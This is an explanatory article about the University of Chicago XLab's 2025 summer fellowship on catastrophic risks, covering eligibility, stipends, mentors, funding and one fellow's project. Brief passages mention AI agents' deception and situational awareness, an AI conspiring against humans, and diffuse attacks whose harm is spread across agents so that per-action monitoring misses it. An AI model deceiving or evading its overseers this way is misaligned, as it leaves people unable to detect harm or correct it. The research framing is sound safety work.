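# The UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship in 2025

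## What was the 2025 fellowship, and how did students get a place?

The XLab Summer Research Fellowship is a ten-week program at the University of Chicago in which undergraduate and graduate students earn a stipend while doing research on threats to humanity. The Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, has run it each summer since 2022. XLab scheduled the 2025 program for June 16 to August 22 and expected to fund 10 to 20 students, whom it calls fellows. They could work on artificial intelligence, pathogens, nuclear weapons or related dangers, and could come from any university in the United States.

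### The laboratory

Daniel Holz, a physicist who studies black holes, gravitational waves and cosmology, is XLab's founding director. According to his University of Chicago faculty biography, *Daniel Holz*, he also chairs the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and so helps set the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe.

In spring 2021, Holz and the sociologist James Evans taught "Are We Doomed? Confronting the End of the World" to more than 75 undergraduates. University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?* describes the class as a sort of proving ground for XLab. The lab's founding date is unclear. The magazine's article evidently dates from 2023, since it treats that year's Doomsday Clock setting as current, and it describes XLab as "still in the planning stages", yet the first summer program had run the year before.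 Probably the teaching came first and the lab formed around it. The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023), a grant summary from July 2023, is consistent with this. It lists XLab's activities at the time as a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and the summer program, with a minor in existential risk studies as the eventual goal.

XLab is part of the university's Physical Sciences Division, and a University of Chicago job advertisement lists it under the Enrico Fermi Institute, a physics research institute, although its subjects include epidemics and interstate conflict. In *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, a Physics Today article (Feder, 2026), Holz argues that physicists have a moral responsibility to deal with the dangers that scientific advances bring. He adds that cosmologists may see humanity's fragility more readily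 than most people because they are used to thinking about the size and age of the universe.

The lab's name needs some unpacking. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Nuclear war shows how far apart the two can lie. Robert Rosner, an astrophysicist and a former chair of the Bulletin's board, told the University of Chicago Magazine that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to kill agriculture all over the world. Nobody would deny that this is a global catastrophe. Whether it would also be an existential one is a harder question. The evolutionary biologist David Jablonski pointed out in the same article that people live everywhere from Antarctica to the high Himalayas, and that in the fossil record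 a wide range is among the things that best help a species survive an upheaval. Jablonski fears misery more than extinction. (A war with survivors would still count as existential if they could never rebuild, so the argument from geography does not settle the matter.)

Applicants in 2025 could choose to study disasters that humanity would survive, such as a severe pandemic. XLab's call for applications mentioned threats to "global security" and "global catastrophe", and the word "existential" appeared only in the lab's name.

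Most research centers in this area concentrate on a single danger, such as climate change or nuclear war. Feder counts XLab among a handful that study several, along with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. Holz studies these dangers together because they tend to occur together. He told Feder that the worry about AI is generally "AI plus something else", and he named nuclear command and control, infrastructure, cyberattacks and disinformation. Understanding or reducing the threats requires looking at how they connect. S. M. Amadae, the Cambridge center's director, similarly argued that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all lead to food shortages, so work on resilience can help against more than one of them.

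Holz added that students want to be broadly informed and find it unsatisfying to choose one threat and ignore the rest. This has no bearing on whether the threats are connected, but it may be the better argument for a mixed summer program. A ten-week project needs a narrow question, so a fellow who spends the summer on wastewater testing will not get to study the connections. That fellow could still talk to another who is working on missiles.

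### The terms

JoNeedsSleep (2025) set out the terms of the 2025 fellowship in *Call for Applications*, posted on February 18 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. The program would run in person on the university's campus for ten working weeks. Fellows would pursue a project alone or in a team, with a mentor who knew the subject and one-to-one support from program staff.

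XLab fellows could take $7,500 with free housing and dining on campus, or $9,500 without them. A separate University of Chicago listing gives the same figures and confirms that the choice was the fellow's. The $2,000 difference comes to $200 a week. A student from out of town would have come out ahead by living off campus only if a room and food together cost less than that, so the larger stipend mainly suited people who already had somewhere to live in Chicago. The stipends alone would have cost XLab between $75,000, for ten fellows all living on campus, and $190,000, for twenty all living elsewhere.

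The program was open to undergraduate and graduate students "studying in the United States", from all majors, universities and experience levels. That wording included international students at American universities, but apparently excluded Americans at foreign universities and people who had graduated and were no longer studying. The previous year's call, *Applications open UChicago XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, had also required US work authorization, which under its terms could include a student's F-1 visa. The 2025 call doesn't include this condition. XLab may have dropped it or left it for the application form.

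### The subjects

XLab invited "solution-oriented" research on emerging threats and gave AI as its first example. Work on AI in this field falls into two broad areas, AI safety and AI governance. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. AI governance is the study and design of laws, institutions and policies for developing and using AI. Jo Jiao, a Chicago undergraduate who helped start XLab's student AI safety group, told Feder that there were two main areas of risk. Malicious people might use AI for harmful purposes, or a very capable system might itself conspire against humans. A technical project or a policy paper could address either risk.

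Pathogens, both natural and engineered, and nuclear weapons were next on the list. Martin Rees, the astrophysicist who co-founded the Cambridge center, told Feder that building a nuclear weapon is detectable, whereas a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen. Researchers working on arms control can therefore assume some means of verification, while those working on engineered disease have to work out what monitoring is possible at all and how intrusive it would have to be.

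XLab called the last group "risk multipliers" and gave as examples climate-induced migration, the vulnerability of critical infrastructure, and conflict between states. XLab did not define the term in the call, but Holz had earlier called disinformation a "threat multiplier", arguing that people who cannot agree on basic facts will struggle to deal with any other danger. If XLab meant the same thing in 2025, a risk multiplier is a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. Conflict between states is the clearest case, since it raises the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon.

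Feder's article includes some past research topics, without dates, that give an idea of the scale of project these headings produced:

- strategies for deterring an Iran capable of building nuclear weapons
- the climate consequences of nuclear winter
- wastewater testing as a way to monitor pandemics
- situational awareness and deception in AI agents, where situational awareness means a system's grasp of its own circumstances, for instance whether it is undergoing a test

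All of these are much narrower than the threats they belong to.

The list in the 2025 call also differs from the one Holz started with. In the 2021 course the "headline threats" were nuclear war, climate change and, increasingly, disinformation, while AI and pandemics were not yet headline threats. The 2025 list gave prominence to AI and pathogens, included climate change only as a cause of migration, and left out disinformation. This is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because XLab introduced the list with "such as" and might still have accepted a good proposal on disinformation. Still, the change is consistent with what is known about XLab's funding. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2025), the record of a grant to XLab that May, traces the award to a request for work on risks from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society drastically. In an earlier call,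 *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory's 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*, XLab expected at least half the projects to concern AI, but it announced no such share for 2025.

### The selection

Applications were due at 11:59 p.m. on March 9 in the applicant's own time zone, nineteen days after the LessWrong post. XLab advised applicants to spend no more than three hours on the application and sent them to its website for the form.

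The application questions and the criteria for judging the answers are not in the call or the university's listing, and they do not seem to be public anywhere else. It is also unclear whether applicants had to propose a project. In three hours, an applicant could sketch a research question and explain why it matters, but could hardly work out a method and review the literature, so XLab presumably did not expect a finished proposal from anyone who did not already have one.

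XLab likely gave promising applicants an interview in 2025, as it had in 2023 and 2024, when interviews lasted 30 minutes, but this is undocumented. The 2025 call is much shorter than the earlier ones and doesn't mention any stage after the written form or a date for decisions.

The number of applicants and the final size of the cohort are also unknown, so nobody outside XLab can say how hard it was to get in. The figure of 10 to 20 was a forecast made before XLab had read any applications, and such forecasts have not been reliable. Holz told Feder in 2026 that more than 100 students had taken part since 2022. That is at most five summers, including 2026, and five cohorts of 20 would total exactly 100. Unless Holz was counting loosely, at least one cohort must have had more than 20 students, but it may not have been the 2025 cohort.

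### Whom XLab was looking for

Without selection criteria to go on, the best evidence of whom XLab wanted is its eligibility rules, which were broad. The program required no particular degree, earlier research or record of interest in catastrophic risk, so in principle it was open to people who had never worked on these problems. XLab recruited nationally, and free housing made the fellowship practical for students from other states. By contrast, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*, a ten-week program on much the same themes in the same year, accepted only Stanford students.

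The range of subjects also suggests that the fellowship was open to newcomers. A political scientist could work on interstate conflict, or a biologist on pathogens, without first becoming an expert on AI. Holz's stated ambition is a new academic discipline, and Jiao described university students as the start of the "talent pipeline". A lab trying to build a field gains more from a capable newcomer than from someone who would have entered it anyway. By contrast, XLab's next call, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, sought applicants for 2026 who were already committed to careers in AI safety or nuclear security.

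There are two reasons to be cautious about calling the program entry-level. First, XLab advertised it on LessWrong under the label "AI Alignment Fieldbuilding", which the forum uses for efforts to bring more people into research on making AI systems behave as intended. Readers who follow that label are mostly not newcomers. The university also listed the fellowship on its website for graduate students, which would have reached a less specialized but local audience.

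The second is that open eligibility determines who may apply, but not necessarily who gets in. One 2025 fellow, William L. Anderson, came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, so XLab did not admit only UChicago students. But he was not a beginner by the usual standards, since he had directed the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, a campus group, as an undergraduate. One fellow is not enough to judge the whole cohort, but if most of the others had similar backgrounds, the 2025 program was closer in practice to the 2026 one than the two calls for applications suggest.

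## Who mentored the 2025 fellows, and what did they produce?

William L. Anderson, the Wisconsin student, is the only 2025 fellow whose project and mentor are both on record, though XLab had planned for 10 to 20 fellows. He studied the security of systems in which several AI agents run critical infrastructure. His mentor was Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact. Anderson gave a talk at an XLab research seminar, but he lists no paper from the project.

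### Mentors and staff

XLab mentioned mentors and staff support in one sentence of the call that JoNeedsSleep posted. It did not name any mentors or explain who would find them or how often they would meet the fellows. XLab had used the same sentence a year earlier in the University of Chicago's *Existential Risk Laboratory's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship*. Staff may have copied it, so it may not reflect any changes they made for 2025.

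In the call, an "independent" project is one that a fellow does alone rather than in a team. Good Ventures uses the word more broadly in its grant record, where it describes the whole fellowship as support for "independent research projects". This probably means that fellows pursued their own projects rather than working on part of a professor's research. XLab explicitly told 2026 applicants that the program was not a research assistantship. If the same was true in 2025, a mentor could warn a fellow that a question was too broad, but the fellow decided whether to change it.

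How XLab matched mentors with fellows in 2025 is undocumented. For the following summer, XLab made fellows responsible for finding and contacting experts themselves, with help from staff, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. Anderson could have found Hammond this way, or XLab could have introduced them. Hammond's specialty is so close to Anderson's topic that somebody must have chosen the mentor to suit the project, or the project to suit the mentor. The pairing shows that XLab was willing to use mentors from outside the university.

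Staff matter more when a fellow's mentor works elsewhere, because the mentor may talk to the fellow only every week or two, perhaps by video, and miss problems that staff on campus might notice. The University of Chicago's later job advertisement, *XLab Nuclear Program Lead*, gives the best description of what XLab expects its staff to do for students. The person hired would connect students working on nuclear risk with mentors, resources and opportunities to publish, and would work with faculty to keep the students' projects on track. But the advertisement lists a July 2025 conference among XLab's past work, so XLab wrote it when the 2025 fellowship was at least half over. It is unclear whether anyone had these duties that summer.

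Mentors and staff could do little in ten weeks for a fellow who lacked the technical skills a project required. *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide*, the developers' announcement of online lessons and coding exercises, says that gaps in technical knowledge had held back some accepted fellows, and that other applicants were rejected because they could not show the skills for experimental work on AI safety or security. It gives no year for either problem, so neither necessarily occurred in 2025. Still, the fellowship's open eligibility rules should not be read as an offer to train beginners in machine learning.

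Anderson was probably not among those who struggled. In summer 2024 he had completed the curriculum of the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches the programming needed for AI safety research. XLab later told applicants for 2026 that it expected fellows with technical projects to have completed this course or something similar.

### Anderson's project

An AI agent is a system that acts toward a goal, for example by operating software, rather than only answering questions. A multi-agent system contains several agents, which may share information or divide up a job. Testing each agent alone is not enough to show that such a system is secure. One agent may rely on another's report without being able to check it, so an error or a deception can spread, and the operator may struggle to trace where it began. In critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply,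 the people who depend on the service suffer the consequences.

The title of Anderson's seminar talk, "Diffuse Attacks on Multi-Agent AI Systems", gives a better idea of his angle. AI safety researchers generally call an attack diffuse when the harm comes from many small actions, none of which would do serious damage alone, rather than from a single dramatic act such as shutting down a power station. If Anderson used the word in this sense, he was studying a detection problem. An operator who reviews actions one at a time may find nothing worth stopping, because the evidence is in the pattern. With several agents, the pattern may be spread across them, so even a complete record of one agent's behavior would look harmless.

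This fits XLab well, since AI and infrastructure is one of the pairings that worry Holz. A fellow can evidently study how threats connect in a ten-week project if they pick just one connection.

Anderson describes the topic and names his adviser, but does not report an experiment, the AI models he used or a finding. He may have built a simulation and measured how often attacks succeeded, or he may have analyzed conceptually where such systems are vulnerable. The project therefore can't be used as evidence of how dangerous diffuse attacks are or which defenses work.

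Anderson gave two more talks on closely related subjects in 2025, "Multi-Agent Security Risks" at the International Conference on Information Systems and "Security Risks in Multi-Agent AI Systems" at an event called the Advanced AI Congressional Exposition. These are harder to credit to the fellowship than his seminar talk, which he gave at XLab on the subject he had studied there. He does not connect either of them with XLab, and the second may have come before the fellowship. He gives only the year for each talk, but if his list runs from newest to oldest, as such lists usually do, the congressional event was the earliest of his six talks that year and came before his talk to a summer reading group. In that case, he was probably interested in multi-agent security before he met his fellow researchers in Chicago, or very soon after, and the summer gave him time to turn a broad interest into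 a narrower question.

### After the summer

Anderson kept working on the subject after he graduated in December 2025. In January 2026 he joined MATS, a program that pairs newer AI safety researchers with established ones, to work on multi-agent security with Christian Schroeder de Witt, whose research group is at Oxford. On his website, he thanks both Hammond and Schroeder de Witt for their mentorship.

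Anderson's place in MATS is about as good a next step as XLab could have hoped for from a program meant to start research careers. It is hard to judge how much XLab contributed. Anderson had already taken ARENA and led a campus AI safety group, so he might well have got into MATS after spending the summer elsewhere. The fellowship most plausibly helped by giving him a summer of work on multi-agent security, under a specialist, shortly before he joined a group focused on that subject.

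Anderson still called himself an XLab research fellow around the time of his graduation, months after the program had ended. XLab had told applicants in 2024 that some fellows might continue as affiliate researchers, so he may have had such an arrangement, or may just have kept the title. He has since become an adviser to Second Look Research, which repeats published AI safety studies to check their results. Its fellowship was the other summer program that XLab ran in 2026.

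### Governance, nuclear and biological projects

No public record links a project on AI governance, nuclear weapons or pathogens to the 2025 cohort. XLab invited work on all three topics, so some fellows probably did it, but their names, mentors and results are not public.

Feder's August 2026 article lists past topics, such as wastewater testing and the deterrence of Iran, without dating them, so each could come from any of the four summers from 2022 to 2025. The Iran topic is not necessarily from 2025, even though Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, the month the fellowship began. Analysts have written about deterring a nuclear-capable Iran for some twenty years.

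Other student work connected to XLab is also easy to mistake for the fellowship's. XLab supports student research throughout the year, and its undergraduate AI safety group runs research groups and a separate fellowship on AI governance, security and safety. A student who thanks XLab in a paper, or lists an XLab fellowship on a résumé, may never have been in the summer program. A summer fellow's publications may also be separate from the fellowship. Anderson has written on relations between the United States and South Korea under expanding export controls, and has been working with Morgan Plummer on the deterrence of superintelligence. He lists both separately from his summer project, though either subject would have suited XLab.

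The fellows may have achieved more than the few known papers suggest. XLab asked for a publication or other written product in its 2026 call, but not in its 2025 call. A 2025 fellow could have finished with a seminar talk, a memo for a government office or a good reason to drop the question. A journal article begun in summer 2025 might also still be in review at the end of 2026, though a preprint, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, would normally have appeared by then. The shortage of known papers is therefore some evidence against a large number of finished technical papers, but very little evidence about policy work.

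### The Nobel Laureate Assembly

The best-documented XLab event that summer was the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a conference that XLab helped organize but that was not part of the fellowship. According to the University of Chicago job advertisement, 129 Nobel laureates signed the declaration that came out of it.

Outrider's *Nobel Laureate Assembly* lists an event called "Communicating Nuclear Risk and Annihilation" for July 16, 2025, at the David Rubenstein Forum, the university's conference center. That day was the eightieth anniversary of the first nuclear test. It was also the Wednesday of the fellowship's fifth week, so the fellows should have been on campus. Neither Feder nor Outrider mentions them in connection with the assembly.

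## How did 2025 compare with other editions?

The 2025 fellowship was much like those of 2023 and 2024. XLab again offered ten weeks on campus, a choice of several threats to study, and places for students with little experience. The first edition, in 2022, had a different name and was probably two weeks longer. The biggest change came in 2026, when XLab limited the program to AI and nuclear security and began looking for applicants already committed to one of those fields.

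| Year | Length | Subjects | Pay | Who could apply | Expected fellows | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 weeks (probably) | AI, biosecurity | Unknown | Undergraduate and graduate students | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | 10 weeks | AI safety and governance, biosecurity, nuclear safety, extreme climate change | $7,000 with housing and meals, or $9,600 without | Undergraduate and graduate students with US work authorization | 10–20 | Unknown |
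| 2024 | 10 weeks | AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons, risk multipliers | $7,500, with optional free housing and meals | Undergraduate and graduate students with US work authorization | Unknown | Literature review, white paper, full paper or policy report |
| 2025 | 10 weeks | AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons, risk multipliers | $7,500 with housing and meals, or $9,500 without | Undergraduate and graduate students studying in the US | 10–20 | Unknown |
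| 2026 | 10 weeks | AI safety and security, nuclear security | $10,000 with housing and meals, plus $4,000 for computing on technical projects | Students and early-career researchers with US work authorization | 15–20 | Journal article, workshop submission, white paper or equivalent |

The cohort sizes are XLab's forecasts, and they look low. Holz gave Feder a total of more than 100 participants, which is an average of more than 20 a summer if he counted the 2026 fellows and more than 25 if he didn't.

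### The first summer

The fellowship began as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, which advertised a full-time, twelve-week program for students who wanted to reduce the risks from advances in AI and biosecurity and to inform government policy on them. The undated advertisement, on what appears to be the website of the university's effective altruism group, almost certainly describes the 2022 program. It shows only what the organizers planned, so the program may not have lasted twelve weeks. By spring 2023 the organizers were using the name XLab, had cut the program to ten weeks and had added nuclear weapons and climate change to its topics.

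When Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended the first grant, it described the Chicago School of Existential Risk simply as a research fellowship program. The fellowship therefore seems to have been the whole organization at that point, and the lab probably grew out of both the fellowship and Holz's course.

### The 2023 fellows

XLab had settled on its format by 2023. The on-campus package that year included a furnished room, probably shared, and three meals a day in the university's dining halls. Applicants only had to have permission to work in the United States and be willing to spend the summer in Chicago. They didn't need a research proposal, because staff and a mentor would help them find a question and narrow it. XLab presented the summer partly as a way for students to find out whether research suited them or whether they wanted to pursue existential risk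 as a subject.

XLab's call for the following year included six quotations from that cohort. In five of them, fellows praised their peers, and three of those five fellows had not expected to gain so much from the others. One had anticipated "just me and my mentor working on a research project", but also learned about nuclear and biological threats from the weekly workshops and group meetings. Another said that conversations with other fellows provided the basic understanding of AI needed for a research report. These accounts modestly support Holz's preference for studying several threats together. No one praised a mentor in the six quotations, though XLab may have chosen to emphasize the social side.

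Two fellows wrote about testing their fit for research. One found individual research more intensive and independent than anything they had done before, and learned which ways of working suited them. The other arrived with little confidence, "fully planning to just write a governance report", and left knowing that they could start and finish a technical project. A list of publications would not show benefits like these, or the benefit to a student who discovers in ten weeks that they dislike research and so avoids starting a doctorate.

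However, the quotations can't be used to measure the program's results. XLab chose them to persuade people to apply and had no reason to print a complaint. If the cohort had 10 to 20 fellows, as forecast, the six quoted made up 30 to 60 percent of it, so XLab was not relying on one or two enthusiasts, but the rest may have been less happy. The six also described only the summer, not what they did afterward. One thought the fellowship was far better than learning the same skills alone would have been, but this was a guess, since that fellow had not spent the summer learning alone.

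XLab also told 2024 applicants that earlier fellows had often known little about the topics or about research and had been "extremely successful nonetheless". It didn't explain what counted as success. It gave those applicants a link to the 2023 fellows and their projects, and in 2025 it referred applicants to details of the 2024 program. Its 2026 announcement doesn't point to the 2025 fellows in a similar way, which is one reason their work is harder to trace. The quotations suggest that the 2023 cohort produced at least one technical project and one research report, and that some fellows worked in teams. This is too little evidence to show whether that cohort was more productive than Anderson's.

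### What changed between 2024 and 2025

XLab's description of the fellowship changed very little. The University of Chicago listing for 2024 and the 2025 call that JoNeedsSleep posted share the sentence about mentors and list the same threats in the same order. One staff member was a contact for applicants in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The clearest difference was in pay. In 2024, fellows who turned down the free room apparently received nothing extra. In 2025, XLab paid them an additional $2,000, restoring a 2023 option at a slightly lower rate. A student who already had an apartment in Chicago would have earned $9,600 in 2023, $7,500 in 2024 and $9,500 in 2025.

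XLab also changed the application timetable. In 2024 it gave priority to applications that arrived by March 15, accepted others until March 22, interviewed promising applicants and planned to announce decisions in the first week of April. The 2025 call set a single deadline of March 9. XLab suggested spending at most an hour and a half on the form in 2023, estimated two and a half hours in 2024, and suggested at most three hours in 2025. The form may have become more demanding, or XLab may have learned how long applicants took to complete it.

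The 2024 call is much more informative about the work itself. XLab listed ten published studies as examples of the topics and methods it wanted to see:

- Two were about AI alone. One dealt with computing power as a means of governing AI, and the other assessed the trustworthiness of GPT language models.
- Two combined AI with another danger. One examined whether language models might escalate a military or diplomatic crisis. The other was a red-team study, in which researchers play the part of attackers, on AI and large-scale biological attacks.
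- Four were about nuclear weapons. Their subjects were Russian doctrine on non-strategic weapons, upgrades to Russia's nuclear-capable submarines, how to deter an enemy without risking a nuclear winter, and seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war.
- Two were about biology, namely the cryptography involved in screening DNA and the sharing of data for pathogen surveillance.

None was mainly about migration or infrastructure, although XLab had invited work on both. The risk multipliers may therefore have mattered less in practice than their place in the call implies. The list also suggests what XLab would have welcomed in 2025, when it invited work on the same threats but gave no examples. Anderson's project on AI agents and infrastructure would have fitted well with the studies that combined AI with another danger.

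In 2024, XLab adjusted its expectations to each fellow's experience. A beginner could finish with a literature review, while a more experienced fellow might write a full paper or a policy report. Fellows also took part in peer review sessions, research workshops and discussions with guest speakers. They had to treat the program as their main commitment, and could not take a full course load or work long hours elsewhere unless it was directly relevant to their project. XLab repeated this rule in 2026. It probably applied in 2025 too, but it isn't in the 2025 call.

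### The 2026 program

In 2026 XLab wanted fellows to work on AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the overlap between them. Most of the 2024 examples would still have qualified. The seaweed study would arguably have been more welcome than before, because XLab now said nuclear experts had neglected what happens after a detonation, including nuclear winter and civil defense. The two biology studies would not have qualified. XLab explained why it wanted more people working on AI and nuclear weapons but gave no reason for leaving out pathogens.

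XLab argued in part that AI safety is a young field. Researchers have not agreed on its basic problems, and XLab argued that the literature is shallow enough for a dedicated junior researcher to reach the frontier within months. It considered the overlap with nuclear security even more neglected because very few people know both subjects well.

The program lasts only ten weeks, so a beginner who needed months to reach the frontier of either field would get there at about the time the summer ended. XLab's ideal applicant for 2026 therefore had a "demonstrated commitment" to a career in one of the two fields, knew its open questions and could work independently. The fellowship would give that person time to produce a substantial piece of work as its sole or lead author. Policy projects still didn't require a technical background, and XLab encouraged people to apply even if they doubted that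 they were ready.

Some of the 2023 fellows would have struggled to meet this standard. One fellow quoted by XLab had been so new to the subject that they knew hardly anyone else interested in it. The 2025 call was open to all majors and experience levels, which left room for such a student. However, XLab widened eligibility in 2026 by admitting early-career researchers who were no longer students. It also explicitly invited applicants at foreign universities who had permission to work in the United States, whom the 2025 wording seems to have excluded.

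Fellows also had more responsibility for their projects in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023, XLab promised that staff and a mentor would help fellows find a question. In 2026, each fellow had to choose and justify a question, pick the methods and deliver a significant written product. Fellows also had to find their own mentors, though a research manager met regularly with each of them. XLab no longer listed literature reviews as an example of a final product.

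In return, the terms were better. The stipend rose from $7,500 to $10,000 for fellows living on campus, and XLab added money for weekday lunches. XLab no longer advertised a higher rate for people who found their own housing, so a student with an apartment in Chicago gained only $500 over 2025. Technical fellows also received $4,000 in computing support, including credits for commercial AI models. This could matter a great deal to a fellow running experiments on many AI agents, because each test may require many paid requests to a model. Whether XLab covered such costs in 2025 is undocumented.

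### The grants

In June 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded an initial $207,000 over 18 months. It awarded another $285,000 in May 2023 and $301,800 in June 2024. In May 2025 it recommended two grants totaling $380,800. The four rounds come to $1,174,600.

The 2025 total was 26 percent higher than the 2024 grant, but the university's share fell by $57,072 to $244,728, according to Good Ventures. The remaining $136,072 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. There is no documentation of how the charity spent its share on XLab's behalf. Good Ventures also says the grant amount changed in August 2025, the month the fellowship ended, but doesn't give the earlier figure or a reason.

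The $380,800 comes to $38,080 per fellow if there were 10 fellows and $19,040 if there were 20, the range XLab expected. Both figures are far more than the stipend. Stipends for 20 fellows on campus would have cost $150,000, leaving $230,800, or $11,540 per fellow, for rooms, meals and probably staff. The University of Chicago later advertised a full-time assistant job at XLab, paid for by XLab's grants, with duties that include the summer fellowship. The pay is $33 to $40 an hour, or roughly $64,000 to $78,000 a year before benefits.

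These averages are only a rough guide to what a place cost. The cohort may have been larger than XLab expected, and 25 fellows would lower the average to $15,232. Each grant also may not have paid for exactly one summer. The first was meant to last until about the end of 2023, so it overlapped with the second, and the 2024 award was made in the month that year's fellows arrived. Some of the 2025 money may have gone toward 2026 or XLab's work during the rest of the year.

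The Future of Life Institute also granted XLab $380,000 in July 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists the same amount for XLab, from a round that advised the institute and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on what to support, so this is probably the same grant. It is separate from the $380,800 from 2025. Counted once, the grant brings XLab's 2023 awards to about $665,000, including $285,000 from Open Philanthropy, which is well above the known total for 2025.

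In 2026, Feder still named the Future of Life Institute as one of XLab's funders. If money the institute gave in 2023 or later helped pay for the 2025 fellowship, the cost per fellow was higher than an estimate based only on Open Philanthropy's grants.
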